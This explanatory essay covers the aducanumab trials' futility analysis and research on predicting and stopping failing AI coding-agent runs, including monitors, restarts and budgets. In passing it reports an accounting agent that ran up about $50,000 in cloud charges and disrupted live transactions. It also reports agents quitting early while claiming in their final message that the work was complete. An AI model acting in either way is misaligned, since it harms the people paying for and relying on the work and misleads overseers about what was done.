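In August and September 2015, the drug company Biogen started treating patients in two trials of aducanumab, an antibody that targets amyloid, a protein that builds up in the brains of people with Alzheimer's disease. The trials, ENGAGE and EMERGE, had the same design and together enrolled 3,285 patients, who received a high dose, a low dose or a placebo. The main outcome was the change over 78 weeks in a score that covers memory, judgement and daily activities. The score runs from 0 to 18, and higher scores mean worse impairment.

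The protocol called for a futility analysis once about half the patients had reached week 78. Statisticians would calculate conditional power for each trial separately, and a trial could count as futile if its conditional power was below 20%. They would use an estimate pooled from both trials for the future effect, rather than the effect the trial was designed to detect or the trial's own trend.

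The analysis used data up to December 2018 from 1,748 patients, according to Practical Neurology's *Aducanumab Reduced Clinical Decline in Alzheimer's Disease*. Compared with patients on placebo, those on the high dose had declined 18% less in EMERGE and 15% more in ENGAGE. Conditional power was 12% for EMERGE and 0% for ENGAGE, and the data monitoring committee recommended stopping both trials. Biogen (2019) and its partner Eisai announced the decision on 21 March and said it was not based on safety concerns.

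More results had come in while the committee and the company were deciding. With these included, the high dose reduced decline by 22% in EMERGE and increased it by 2% in ENGAGE. *Lessons Learned from Approval of Aducanumab for Alzheimer's Disease* reports that EMERGE scores worsened by 1.74 points on placebo and 1.35 on the high dose. This difference was enough for EMERGE to meet its main goal, and in October 2019 Biogen announced it would apply for approval after all.

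The FDA asked for the futility calculation to be redone using each trial's own trend. The estimated chance of success stayed at 0% for ENGAGE but rose from 12% to 59% for EMERGE.

The formula shows where the difference comes from. If EMERGE was exactly halfway, conditional power of 59% under its own trend implies a Z of about 1.5. The two trials' results nearly cancelled out, so the pooled estimate was close to zero. With Z = 1.5 and no further effect, conditional power is about 10%, close to the 12% that the committee saw. The rule in effect assumed that the drug would do almost nothing for EMERGE's remaining patients, despite the trial's promising results.

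### The approval and the withdrawal

According to FDA's *Draft Questions* (2020), which the agency prepared for its outside advisers, a company normally needs two adequate and well-controlled trials to show that a drug works. Biogen had one trial that suggested its drug worked and one that suggested it didn't, and both had ended early. *Avoiding future controversies in the Alzheimer's disease space* reports that only 1,812 of the 3,285 patients had completed their trial.

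The FDA's staff disagreed among themselves. Its clinical reviewers called the effect in EMERGE "robust", while its statisticians saw "compellingly conflicting phase 3 evidence", a phrase quoted in NeurologyLive's *Aducanumab Approval Not Recommended by FDA Advisory Committee*. In November 2020, none of the outside advisers supported approval. Ten voted against it and one abstained, according to Emerson's *A Case Study in What Can Go Wrong* (2022).

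The FDA nevertheless granted accelerated approval on 7 June 2021. It relied on the drug's reduction of amyloid, which nobody had shown to be a reliable sign of benefit to patients. The European regulator recommended against approval that December, and in April 2022 Medicare, the US insurance programme for older people, limited coverage to patients in randomised trials. In January 2024 Biogen announced it would stop developing and selling aducanumab, and it ended the follow-up trial the FDA had required. It said the reason was a shift of resources to other Alzheimer's drugs, not concerns about safety or efficacy.

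### Two accounts of the mistake

Biogen came to believe that it had stopped a successful trial. In June 2019, the FDA told the company that it would have been better not to declare futility.

Biogen attributed the conflicting results to a change in dose. About two thirds of the patients carried a gene variant, ApoE4, that raises the risk of brain swelling and bleeding on this kind of drug, so the protocol had limited them to 6 mg per kilogram. In March 2017 an amendment raised their limit to 10 mg. Alzforum's *Exposure, Exposure, Exposure?*, a report from the conference where Biogen presented its case, describes the company's view that the change helped patients in EMERGE more than those in ENGAGE.

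The dates make this criticism of the futility analysis at least plausible. Patients who had completed 18 months of treatment by December 2018 must have enrolled by about June 2017, only three months after the amendment. Recruitment continued until July 2018, so the analysis left out most of the people who had been eligible for the higher dose from the start.

Sceptics think EMERGE was the misleading trial. Alzforum's *Aducanumab Still Needs to Prove Itself, Researchers Say* reports the advisers' warning that EMERGE's positive data could be a mirage. If so, the pooled estimate was closer to the truth than EMERGE's own trend, and stopping was reasonable. The dose explanation also came after Biogen had seen the results. Emerson calls such analyses dubious because they group patients by what happened after randomisation. Patients who stay on a full dose for many months may differ from those who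 don't, so the comparison is no longer fair.

Emerson still criticises the futility rule as "poorly chosen (and implemented)". If the drug works, Biogen delayed its approval for years and never produced convincing evidence, and if it doesn't, the FDA should not have approved it. We can't tell from the trials whether it works, because Biogen stopped them before collecting the data that might have shown this.

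### Pooling and the constant trend

Pooling was a sensible plan if the drug had the same effect in both trials. Gallo and Roychoudhury calculated the chance that a 20% rule at halfway would stop a trial in which the drug works as designed:

| Estimate used for the future effect | Chance of reaching the futility threshold |
|---|---|
| The trial's own trend | 9.2% |
| Pooled with a second trial in which the drug works equally well | 4.6% |
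| Pooled with a second trial in which the drug does nothing | 17% |

Pooling halves the risk in the favourable case and nearly doubles it in the other. The interim results should have made the board doubt that it was in the favourable case. If the two trials were equally precise, the gap between +18% and −15% is about two standard errors. Chance would produce a gap that large roughly one time in twenty. This does not prove that the trials differed, but it is a good reason to wait for another look, and the rule said only that a trial below 20% *could* count as futile. Investigators can also plan for disagreement by using a hierarchical model, which borrows less from the other trial when the results diverge.

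The amendment also undermined the assumption that future patients would respond like past ones, because it changed what future patients would receive. Any calculation that projects the interim effect forward makes this assumption, whether it uses one trial or two. Predictive power averages over uncertainty about the effect, but still assumes that the effect is constant across all the data. The board would have had to examine the later patients separately, or postpone the decision until more of them had reached week 78.

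Paul Aisen, a co-author of the trials' main report, and his colleague Rema Raman argued more broadly that futility analyses are risky in Alzheimer's research. Gallo and Roychoudhury accept that some trials don't need them, such as short trials or vaccine trials in which people receive their doses early and then only wait for follow-up. But they point out that if futility analysis is ruled out altogether, no result, however bad, could end a trial for lack of benefit. Patients would continue to accept the drug's unknown long-term risks until the trial reached its planned size.

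## Predicting that a coding run will fail

A clinical trial's board can calculate conditional power, the chance that the trial will succeed given the data so far, because the final result is a sum and some of its terms are already known at an interim look. A coding run has no such formula, so anyone estimating its chance of success has to learn from past runs how to recognize one that will fail. Given that estimate, deciding whether to stop the run is simple arithmetic.

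### When abandoning a run pays

Let p be the chance that the run will still succeed, V the value of a success and c the expected cost of continuing. Continuing gains pV on average, so the run should stop when

pV < c, or equivalently p < c/V

If a solved task is worth $20 and finishing the run will cost another $3, the run should stop when its chance of success is below 15%. Whether the run has already cost $1 or $50 doesn't matter, because stopping won't recover that money. If a failed run would also waste a reviewer's time, c, the cost of finishing the run, should include the expected cost of that time.

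The expected cost of continuing, c, is easy to overestimate because an agent that continues now can still stop later. Suppose a run has a 10% chance of success, an expected gain of $2, and a cost of $3 to finish. If the first 50 cents of that buys a test that will show for certain whether the fix works, the team pays the other $2.50 only one time in ten. The expected cost of continuing is then 0.50 + 0.10 × 2.50 = $0.75, not $3. This is less than the expected gain, so the agent should run the test.

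### When a monitor pays

A monitor costs money to run, and it will stop some runs that would have succeeded. Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *StopLoss*, work out when it lowers the cost per solved task. Let C be what all the runs would cost if nobody stopped them, and S the number that would succeed. Suppose that the monitor's stops avoid a fraction g of C, that running it costs a fraction m of C, and that it stops a fraction r of the successes. The cost per solved task changes from C/S to

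C(1 − g + m) / [S(1 − r)]

This is an improvement only if

g > m + r

If 100 runs cost $1 each and 60 succeed, each solved task costs $1.67. A monitor that stops 20 of the 40 failing runs and 3 of the 60 that would have succeeded, each with 60% of its cost still to come, avoids $13.80 of spending. If the monitor costs $4 to run, g (the share of spending avoided) is 13.8%, and m + r (the monitor's 4% cost plus the 5% of successes lost) is 9%. The cost per solved task then falls to $90.20/57, or $1.58. If the monitor costs $10 to run, the cost per solved task rises to $1.69.

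The condition treats a lost success as something the team can buy back at the average price. That may be true for a company with thousands of interchangeable tasks, but it is wrong for a team that needs a particular bug fixed. In the example, the $4 monitor saves $9.80 overall and loses three solved tasks. If each was worth $20, the team has given up $60 to save $9.80. To be worth having, the monitor has to satisfy

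C(g − m) > rSV

Better agents make failure prediction harder because fewer of their runs fail. If 95 of 100 runs would succeed, a monitor that stops 5% of the good runs would lose nearly five of them to catch at most five failures.

### Limiting false stops with E-valuator

Many monitors produce a score after each step, for example by asking a second model how likely the run is to succeed. Stopping a run when its score falls below some small number can end a large share of the runs that would have succeeded, even if the scores are accurate. *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2026) gives an example, scaled here to 10,000 runs. The monitor correctly gives 9,900 of them a 0.5% chance of success and the other 100 a 50% chance, so about 50 runs would succeed in each group. A rule that stops every run with less than a 1% chance therefore loses about half of all the successes.

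Whether that is a bad rule depends on the goal. If finishing a run costs more than 0.5% of the value of a success, the team should stop all 9,900. But a team that has promised to lose no more than 5% of its successes needs a different way to set the threshold. E-valuator, first posted in December 2025, provides one for any monitor that produces scores.

The team starts with past runs whose outcomes it knows and divides them at random into two sets. It uses one set to learn how scores differ between failing and successful runs. For each step t, it trains a simple classifier that reads all the scores up to that step and estimates the chance of success. It then converts that chance into a ratio:

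M(t) = [P(failure | scores) / P(success | scores)] × [P(success) / P(failure)]

The likelihood ratio is how much more common a run's series of scores is among failing runs than among successful ones. If 60% of past runs succeeded and the classifier now gives the current run a 20% chance of success, the ratio is (0.8/0.2) × (0.6/0.4) = 6. The second factor removes the effect of the overall success rate, so the ratio reflects only the evidence from this run.

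If the ratio were exact, it would be an e-process, and stopping runs when it reached 20 would limit false stops to 5%. But when the researchers applied this kind of threshold to estimated ratios, false stops exceeded the limit on several datasets.

The team corrects for this with the other set of past runs. For every successful run in that set, it records the highest value the ratio reached, because a single crossing is enough to end a run. It sorts these peaks and picks a threshold that few of them exceed, with the same safety margin as in the replay of a single rule (four stops among 100 successful runs for a 10% limit). For a 5% limit at 95% confidence, the team needs at least 59 successful runs. With fewer, E-valuator sets the threshold at infinity and never stops a run.

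The guarantee has the same form as the one in *Conformal Thinking*, and it too covers only new runs from the same population as the past ones. Here, the new runs must also use the same monitor. The guarantee limits the share of successful runs that the rule stops, but it gives no assurance about how many failing runs the rule will catch or how many of its stops will be correct.

How many failing runs the rule catches depends on the scores. Sadhuka and colleagues tested it on maths problems and question answering, where runs are much shorter than in a large codebase. On HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from more than one article, E-valuator caught 78% of the failing runs and stopped 31% of the good ones, with a loose 40% limit. Raw scores, with the threshold set the same way, caught only 36% of the failing runs.

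On a set of maths problems, E-valuator used 84% of the tokens and kept 86% of the correct answers. In the break-even condition, g is 16% and r is 14%, so the monitor reduces the cost per correct answer only if it costs less than 2% of the agent's own bill.

### StopLoss on two benchmarks

StopLoss (October 2026) is a monitor designed to be cheap enough to run that it meets that condition on coding tasks. Liang and colleagues trained small language models on 61,315 excerpts from runs by OpenAI's models. Each excerpt contains the step number and the last three actions with their output. They labelled each excerpt with the final outcome of its run, so every excerpt from a failing run is treated as an example of when to abort, even if nothing had gone wrong yet.

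During a run, five of these models read the latest excerpt at step 5 and every third step after that. The scaffold stops the run if their average failure score reaches a threshold. Each check by all five models costs about $0.00024.

The researchers set the threshold for runs by GPT-5.6 Luna, an inexpensive OpenAI model, using 90 successful runs on tasks from another collection, SWE-rebench. They aimed for 5% false stops, so the rule could stop at most four of the 90. As in E-valuator, they used each run's highest score, but they added no safety margin. With E-valuator's margin at 95% confidence, the rule could not have stopped any of the 90.

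They then replayed the rule on SWE-bench Verified and on Python tasks from SWE-bench Pro. They also gave the same excerpts to general-purpose models acting as judges. The table compares StopLoss with the judge that ranked failures best in each setting. AUC here is the chance that a monitor gives a failing run a higher failure score than a successful run at a similar level of spending. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

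| Benchmark and agent | Monitor | AUC | Successes kept | Failures stopped | Monitoring cost | Change in cost per solved task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verified, GPT-5.6 Luna | StopLoss | 0.62 | 99.0% | 5.0% | $0.44 | −4.5% |
| Verified, GPT-5.6 Luna | GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.63 | 91.8% | 20.2% | $33.20 | +116.8% |
| Verified, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | StopLoss | 0.56 | 100% | 0% | $0.44 | +0.2% |
| Verified, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Opus 5 | 0.75 | 95.7% | 32.3% | $127.13 | +34.7% |
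| Pro, GPT-5.6 Luna | StopLoss | 0.61 | 72.2% | 43.5% | $0.20 | −24.2% |
| Pro, GPT-5.6 Luna | GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.66 | 86.8% | 29.0% | $15.36 | +59.3% |
| Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | StopLoss | 0.58 | 91.6% | 19.8% | $0.30 | −30.6% |
| Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Opus 5 | 0.70 | 95.3% | 31.1% | $34.59 | −26.5% |

Claude Opus 5 was the best predictor in the study, but it cost more than it saved on Verified, where its stops avoided 16.0% of the agent's costs and running it added 44.9%. On Pro, where Sonnet's runs cost more, Opus saved enough to cover its own cost. It also let more successful runs finish on Pro than StopLoss did, and stopped more failing ones.

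With Luna as the agent, StopLoss had almost the same AUC on Verified and Pro, but it stopped successful runs at very different rates. Against a target of 5%, it stopped 1% of successful runs on Verified (3 of 306) and 28% on Pro (40 of 144). It stopped only 30 failing runs on Pro, so most of its stops there were mistakes.

Liang and colleagues suggest two reasons. Successful runs were longer on Pro, with a median of 16 steps instead of 13, so they could be checked more often and had more chances to cross the threshold. Their scores may also have shifted. The shift probably matters far more, because the longer median adds only one check, at step 14. If three checks produce 1% false stops, a fourth similar check would raise the total to about 1.3%, far below 27.8%. AUC can't reveal such a shift, because if every run's score rises by the same amount, the ranking stays the same while many more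 runs cross the threshold. A safety margin like E-valuator's wouldn't have been enough, since it accounts for chance variation in the sample but not for a new kind of task.

On Pro, the stops cut total spending by about 45% and eliminated 28% of the successes, so the cost per solved task fell by 24.2%. The trade is worthwhile only if a solved task is worth less than about 1.6 times what it normally costs to produce. On Verified, StopLoss saved about $1.55 over 425 runs and lost three solved tasks, which is worthwhile only if a fixed bug is worth less than about 52 cents.

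Individual runs show what the monitor responds to. In one false stop, the agent repeatedly tried to recover a stuck terminal. The failure score reached 0.955 at step 20, but the agent would have gone on to fix the bug. In a typical missed failure, the agent's own tests passed and it was ready to submit, so the score never rose above 0.55. The patch then failed the hidden tests.

### Hard tasks and bad attempts

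A run can fail because the task is too hard for the agent or because that particular attempt went wrong. An ordinary AUC does not separate these two causes. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two bugs in Django, a Python web framework. An agent tried to fix each bug ten times, and succeeded nine times on one and once on the other.

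A predictor that uses no data from the runs could give every attempt at the easy bug a failure score of 0.1 and every attempt at the hard bug 0.9. The ten failures and ten successes form 100 pairs of one failure and one success. In 81 pairs, the failure is on the hard bug and the success is on the easy one, so the predictor ranks them correctly. In 18, both runs are on the same bug, so their scores tie and each pair counts as half. The predictor ranks the remaining pair incorrectly. Its AUC is (81 + 9)/100 = 0.90, even though it can't distinguish successful from failed attempts at the same bug.

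Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues found that, in large collections of runs, more than 99.9% of the pairs compared in an ordinary AUC were runs from different tasks or different models. On 80,036 runs by agents built on Llama models, a predictor using only how often the same model failed at the same task reached an AUC of 0.945. That is as high as the best published monitors, whose reported AUCs range from 0.85 to 0.94.

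To measure whether a monitor recognises a bad attempt, researchers have to compare successful and failed runs by the same agent on the same task. In this comparison, the Django predictor scores exactly 0.5. StopLoss's AUC can't include this comparison because each agent ran each task only once.

Srinivasan and colleagues used 147,002 runs from four combinations of model and scaffold to try to predict which attempts at the same task would succeed. They made each prediction after 20,000 tokens, when nearly all runs were still going. Counts of the agent's actions gave a within-task AUC of 0.49 to 0.50, where 0.50 is chance. A small language model fine-tuned on pairs of good and bad attempts at the same task scored 0.50 on new projects, with a confidence interval from 0.48 to 0.51. The result was the same for easy, medium and hard tasks.

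In the largest of the four collections, the within-task AUC rose to 0.54 at 40,000 tokens and 0.56 at 60,000, but by then only 23% of the runs were still going. Even at the end of a run, the share of the developer's fix that the agent's edits overlapped, a measure that uses the correct answer, reached an AUC of only 0.62. This suggests that failed runs often edit much the same code as successful ones.

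The early signal is weak partly because coding agents spend a long time reading before they change any code. *PAUSE* (2026), which tests a way of giving agents a plan partway through a run, found that agents first changed the source code at a median of 60% of the way through. Until then, two attempts at the same bug may look much alike. But this can't be the whole explanation, because by 20,000 tokens, 88% of the runs in the largest collection had already run a test and a third had edited code, and this didn't improve the predictions.

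Weaker agents' failures are easier to predict. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues found that the within-task AUC for the Llama agents, which failed 83% of the time, rose from 0.52 after two turns to 0.65 after twenty. For Qwen3-Coder, a stronger model, it stayed at 0.50, which is no better than chance. The Qwen3-Coder runs are also Srinivasan and colleagues' largest collection, and the two studies share an author, so their agreement is not fully independent evidence.

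### Restarting from scratch

The cause of failure matters much more when deciding whether to restart a run than when deciding whether to abandon the task. If p is low because the task is hard, abandoning it is still right, although a team that could have known this beforehand has wasted the tokens spent so far. Restarting probably won't help, because a new attempt faces the same task.

Restarting makes sense only if the current run is less likely to succeed than a fresh one on the remaining budget. Suppose an agent with a budget of 100 steps solves a task 60% of the time within 100 steps but only 45% of the time within 60. At step 40, a restart makes sense only if the current run has less than a 45% chance of success.

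Srinivasan and colleagues simulated such restarts using recorded runs. At 20,000 tokens, they stopped some runs and gave the rest of the budget to another recorded attempt at the same task. They tested 224 configurations, varying the agent, the total budget and the share of runs to stop. In half of the configurations they stopped the runs with the lowest predicted chance of success, and in the other half they chose runs at random. Letting the original run continue solved more tasks with fewer tokens in 216 configurations and tied with restarting in seven. In the remaining one, restarting solved 0.003 percentage points more of the tasks and used slightly more tokens.

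For SWE-agent with a 75,000-token budget, continuing solved 28.7% of attempts. Restarting the half with the worst scores solved 20.7% and used more tokens.

Stopping runs based on the predictions sometimes beat stopping them at random, by up to 2.0 percentage points, but it did worse in two of the four settings. Srinivasan and colleagues found that 1.7 of the 2.0 points came from choosing which tasks to restart, and the rest from choosing the worse attempts at each task. The rule mostly restarted runs on hard tasks, which would probably have failed anyway.

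Monitors would have to be much more accurate than they are now for early stopping to help. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues simulated monitors of known accuracy that decided at the fifth turn whether to stop a run, and counted how many tasks an agent could solve within a fixed budget. Stopping runs early helped only when the within-task AUC reached about 0.84 to 0.93. Real monitors score between 0.50 and 0.55 at that turn.

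### Restarting with the old edits

Wang, Lyu and colleagues report in *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart* (August 2026) that restarting a run can work. Their monitor is a language model with 0.6 billion parameters that reads the bug report and the run's last eight steps. They trained it on the final outcome and on how many of the failing hidden tests each intermediate patch had fixed. It can't raise an alarm before step 20 of a possible 100.

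After an alarm, the old run continues until it has gone five steps without an edit, so that the scaffold doesn't save a half-finished change. A new run then starts with a clean copy of the code, a fresh budget and no memory of the old conversation. The new agent can look at the old edits, apply them or ignore them. It is told that those edits may be wrong and that it should reproduce the bug first.

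With Qwen3.6-27B and a target of 25% false stops, this raised the share of solved tasks from 66.6% to 71.8%. A restart without the old edits reached only 66.8%. The counts behind these percentages, over 500 runs, explain the difference:

| | Restart with the old edits | Restart from scratch |
|---|---|---|
| Failing runs stopped | 114 | 114 |
| Of these, solved by the new run | 33 | 23 |
| Good runs stopped | 80 | 80 |
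| Of these, lost by the new run | 7 | 22 |
| Net change in solved tasks | +26 | +1 |
| Extra tokens | 43.8% | 18.2% |

Keeping the edits rescued ten more failing runs, and it also saved 15 good runs that the monitor had stopped by mistake. Those 15 runs, shown at the bottom of the table, account for more than half of the benefit. Both kinds of restart followed the same alarms, so keeping the edits reduced the harm from the monitor's mistakes without making the monitor more accurate.

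The column for restarts from scratch also fits the evidence on difficulty. A new attempt succeeded in 58 of the 80 cases where the stopped run would have succeeded, but in only 23 of the 114 where it would have failed. Most of the failing runs were therefore on tasks where a second attempt was likely to fail too.

So the two studies agree about restarts from scratch, which gained almost nothing even with the fresh budget in Wang and colleagues' study. Wang and colleagues did see a gain when they gave the new run both a full budget and the old edits, whereas Srinivasan and colleagues gave it only the remainder of a shared budget and no previous work. That gain took 43.8% more tokens for 5.2 more solved tasks per 100, or the tokens of about 8.4 average runs for each additional success. Wang and colleagues compare this with single runs that had no extra tokens, so it is unclear whether another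 use of the same tokens would have done better.

When Wang and colleagues used the monitor only to stop runs, it saved 20.4% of Qwen3.6-27B's tokens at a target of 5% false stops, compared with 11.4% for a rule based only on the number of steps. These results look better than StopLoss's partly because Wang and colleagues chose the thresholds using the same runs on which they report results. They checked that this made little difference within the benchmark, but they didn't apply the thresholds to a different benchmark, which is where StopLoss had trouble.

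### What a perfect monitor could gain

Some runs go wrong partway through. To measure this directly, Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, took failed runs, rebuilt the exact state of the computer at various steps, and let the agent continue from each state many times. The value of p at a step is the share of continuations from that step that succeed.

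The agent first attempted 150 tasks eight times each. It solved 77 of them every time and failed every attempt at 28 others. Those 28 tasks account for nearly 60% of the failed runs, and restarting them would almost certainly have been useless. The researchers studied 47 failed runs on tasks the agent solved between two and six times out of eight, where a restart has the best chance of helping.

For these tasks, restarting once the measured chance of success had fallen far enough below that of a fresh start raised expected success from 44% to 57%. The measurements therefore helped identify bad attempts, but they took a great deal of computation, with an average of 331 continuations per run. Methods that needed less computation didn't work. When language models read the whole run afterwards and marked the first mistake, the agent's chance of success hadn't fallen at all at about two thirds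 of the steps they marked. Restarting at the marked steps lowered expected success by 3 to 8 percentage points. A live monitor would have less information than these models, which could see how the run continued.

### Acting before the run or late in it

If early signals mostly measure difficulty, it makes sense to estimate difficulty before the run starts. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues cite a predictor that used only properties of the task and reached an AUC of 0.84 on SWE-bench Verified. That is higher than any monitor's AUC in the StopLoss study, although the two kinds of AUC aren't directly comparable. A team can use such a prediction to skip a task, give it a larger budget or send it to a stronger agent. In Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues' replays, choosing which tasks to attempt solved more tasks within a fixed budget than stopping runs early did. The choice of scaffold can matter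 even more. Srinivasan and colleagues found that the same model solved 47.3% of 7,102 tasks in one scaffold and 33.2% in another.

The evidence can be much clearer late in a run. *Analyzing and Mitigating Cost-Inefficient Behaviors in Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that wrote a patch for a Django bug at step 66, then ran one group of tests 22 times and another test 18 times without changing the patch again. It ran out of steps and failed the task. A rule that counts test runs since the last edit would have detected this without a prediction model. Stopping so late saves only the end of the run, but the break-even condition considers only the remaining cost.

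A team that wants a monitor to trigger restarts should first have its agent attempt a sample of tasks several times each. If the monitor can't rank attempts at the same task by how likely they are to succeed, it is only detecting which tasks are hard, and restarting when it predicts failure will mostly repeat the failure. The team should also compare any restart rule with letting the run continue on the same total budget, since a rule can do better than random restarts and still do worse than not restarting.

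## Budgets and the agent's own estimate of its chances

A budget, such as the step caps in current coding tools, stops the agent after a fixed number of steps, tokens, minutes or dollars. It requires no predictions and applies whether the work is hopeless or nearly finished.

A budget guarantees that a run will end, provided that the scaffold enforces it and the agent can't keep working without using the budgeted resource. A monitor that predicts failure can't guarantee this, because if it catches 80% of failing runs, the other 20% can continue indefinitely. With a budget, the team also knows in advance roughly the most it can lose.

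### Internal and external budgets

The guarantee covers only the resource that the budget counts. *BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between an internal budget, which covers the agent's own computation (mainly tokens), and an external budget, which covers what its actions commit elsewhere, such as money or warehouse space. An agent needs only a few hundred tokens to write a command that rents 50 cloud servers, so the command would barely count against a token cap, but the servers could keep running up charges after the run had ended.

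An accounting agent at an unnamed financial company ran up about $50,000 in cloud charges in under an hour, with no attacker involved. Google Cloud and the security firm Mandiant reported the incident, which Pogorelec (2026) covered in *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill*. According to Churchill (2026), in *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill*, the agent was investigating anomalies in a ledger when it encountered a corrupted empty value, and the tool it used to format the record failed. It kept trying to correct the record, making more than 15,000 calls to paid services and disrupting live transactions.

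The calls cost about $3.30 each on average, and the agent made more than four per second. At that rate, a 20-minute time limit, the default in GitHub's agent workflows, would still have allowed about $17,000 in charges. A $100 spending limit would have stopped the agent in about seven seconds.

An agent this fast can also exceed a spending limit if each call's cost is counted only after the call. If 200 such calls were under way when the total reached $100, they could add another $660. Churchill recommends checking the budget before each paid call and also limiting calls per minute. A billing dashboard can't replace these controls because it only shows money already spent.

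### Asking the agent how much more it needs

An agent would waste less of its budget if it could tell partway through that it wasn't going to finish. Lin and colleagues tested whether five models could do this on SWE-bench, a box-pushing puzzle, questions that required searching for facts, and a simulated warehouse. They recorded complete runs first. Then, for each step, they showed the same model the run up to that point and the amount it had used, and asked how much more it would need. The model could answer with a range or declare the task impossible. Because the researchers asked afterwards, the questions couldn't affect the runs.

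In all 20 combinations of model and task, the models underestimated how much they still needed more often than they overestimated it. On SWE-bench, even in successful runs, their predicted ranges contained the true amount only 6.5% to 44% of the time, depending on the model. Claude Opus 4.7 solved the most tasks (72%), but its ranges contained the true amount 30% of the time, compared with 44% for GPT-5.2 Instant, which solved 58%.

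The models also detected failure late. In runs that went on to fail, they still rated the task feasible more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget. That share dropped sharply only in the last fifth of the run.

Even so, the estimates were useful. The researchers calculated what would have happened if the scaffold had ended each run the first time the model answered "impossible":

| Model | Tokens saved on failed runs | Failed runs stopped | Estimates in successful runs that were "impossible" |
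|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 64% | 124 of 215 | 6.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 56% | 123 of 221 | 2.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 50% | 101 of 183 | 3.3% |
| Qwen3 235B | 39% | 140 of 306 | 4.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 28% | 62 of 169 | 2.2% |

The rule lowered the overall success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. The savings are surprisingly large for models that recognise failure so late. This is probably because one "impossible" ends a run, and it can come long before the model gives that answer consistently. Stopping at the first "impossible" also makes false stops more likely, because a good run has to get through every step without one. The last column counts estimates, not runs, so the share of good runs that the rule stops can be higher than the column shows.

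The savings also don't account for the extra model call needed at every step to ask the agent for its estimate. As with an external monitor, these calls can cancel the gain.

Training can improve the estimates, but so far it has helped little with coding. A small model, Qwen2.5-7B, went from 25.5% to about 90% accuracy at judging whether it could finish the box-pushing puzzle. After similar training on SWE-bench, the model was right only 29% of the time, and barely half of its answers were in the required format.

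### Agents that stop with budget left

Agents often stop too early on open-ended work. In *Long-Horizon Scaling*, Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied 665 runs by seven models on AutoLab, which has 36 research-engineering tasks such as speeding up code for graphics chips. Each task has a budget of 2 to 12 hours. The agent can submit work repeatedly and only its best score counts, so continuing can usually raise its score and can't lower it.

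The agent itself ended 65.6% of the runs, after using a median of 32% of the budget. On FrontierSWE, a set of software tasks with a 20-hour limit, 77% of runs ended early.

To find out what triggered these stops, Zheng and colleagues compared runs by the same model on the same task after the same amount of time. Agents tended to stop just after submitting work, whether or not it had improved their score. On AutoLab, the last submission before a stop was a new best only 26% of the time, compared with 47% for the same runs' other submissions. An agent's current score had no measurable effect on whether it stopped. In 87% of these stops, the agent claimed in its final message that the work was complete, although only 10% of all runs included a check of the clock.

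Many of the stops were premature. When an agent stopped, some other runs by the same model were within five points of it and still working. Those runs later gained an average of 4.8 points on AutoLab and 7.2 on FrontierSWE. They may have differed from the stopped runs in other ways, but closer matching on AutoLab showed similar or larger gains.

A scaffold could refuse to let such an agent stop, but it would need a way to tell when more work is worthwhile. Let π be the chance that the next stretch of work produces a new best score, μ the average improvement if it does, and c the cost of the time, expressed in points. Working for that stretch pays if

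πμ > c

A long time without improvement lowers π but has no detectable effect on μ. The size of the next improvement depends mainly on headroom, which is the gap between the run's best score and the score that other runs reach on the task. In one example, two runs by the same model had each used about a tenth of the budget without improving. The run at 65 points later gained 22.7, while the run at 91 gained only 1.0. A rule that stops any run after a fixed time without progress would have ended both.

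A rule based on headroom scored 5.9 points higher on AutoLab than the best simple alternatives given the same working time, and 5.4 points higher on FrontierSWE. But the rule's headroom estimates came from other models' runs on the same task, which a team doing a job for the first time won't have. The rule also needs a score that rises gradually, which an ordinary bug fix doesn't have.

The leftover time is useful even without an estimate of headroom. Starting a new run after the agent quit, and keeping the better result, added 4.4 points on AutoLab and 3.5 on FrontierSWE within the original budget. Taking time from a run that was still working and giving it to a new one lost more than 5 points on each benchmark. Similarly, on SWE-bench, interrupting a run to start again almost never helped.

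Agents have stopping habits even when nobody gives them a budget. Huang and Xiao (2026), in *Compiled Agency*, had coding agents write programs that play games, without a limit or a clock. Most agents that hadn't yet seen evidence of solving the game stopped after an amount of text that depended on the model but hardly on the game. That amount ranged from about 102,000 new input tokens for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 1.3 million for GPT-5.6 Sol. By contrast, all 14 of GPT-6 Astra's voluntary stops came after its own tests had shown that the game was solved.

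### When a stated budget becomes a deadline

In *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) tested whether telling agents their budget helps them stop at the right time. The agents answered questions using a search tool. The researchers made the tool fail by having it return paragraphs from unrelated questions, then recorded how the agent judged each result and what it did next.

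The agents recognised 97–100% of the failed results as useless, but most kept searching anyway. After five useless results in a row, five of the seven agents answered at most 7% of questions. They would often have had a reasonable chance of being right if they had answered. Left to itself, Claude Haiku 4.5 answered only one of 284 questions at that point, but it got 114 right when the scaffold forced it to answer.

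Three small models, with 7 to 8 billion parameters, answered more often when the prompt stated a budget of eight actions, but they tended to answer only on the last one. Doubling the budget moved the answers from the eighth action to the sixteenth. The agents made about twice as many calls to the broken tool and were no more successful.

The stopping rule worked only partly when it was written in the prompt. It worked reliably when the scaffold enforced it, so that after five useless results in a row the model could only answer. Every model then succeeded more often with the broken tool, and doubling the budget no longer delayed the answer.

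A coding scaffold could use the same approach, asking the agent after each test run whether it has made progress and pausing after several negative answers. But this needs testing on code first, because the failed searches in the experiment were worthless, whereas a failed fix can help an agent find the bug.

### What step caps cost in coding

In *More with Less*, Gao and Peng (2025) measured how a stated step limit affects coding. They ran three models from 2025 on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified without a limit, then capped new runs at the 25th, 50th or 75th percentile of each model's run lengths. For Claude Sonnet 4, those caps were 44, 52 and 64 steps. After every step, the scaffold gave the agent the number of steps remaining.

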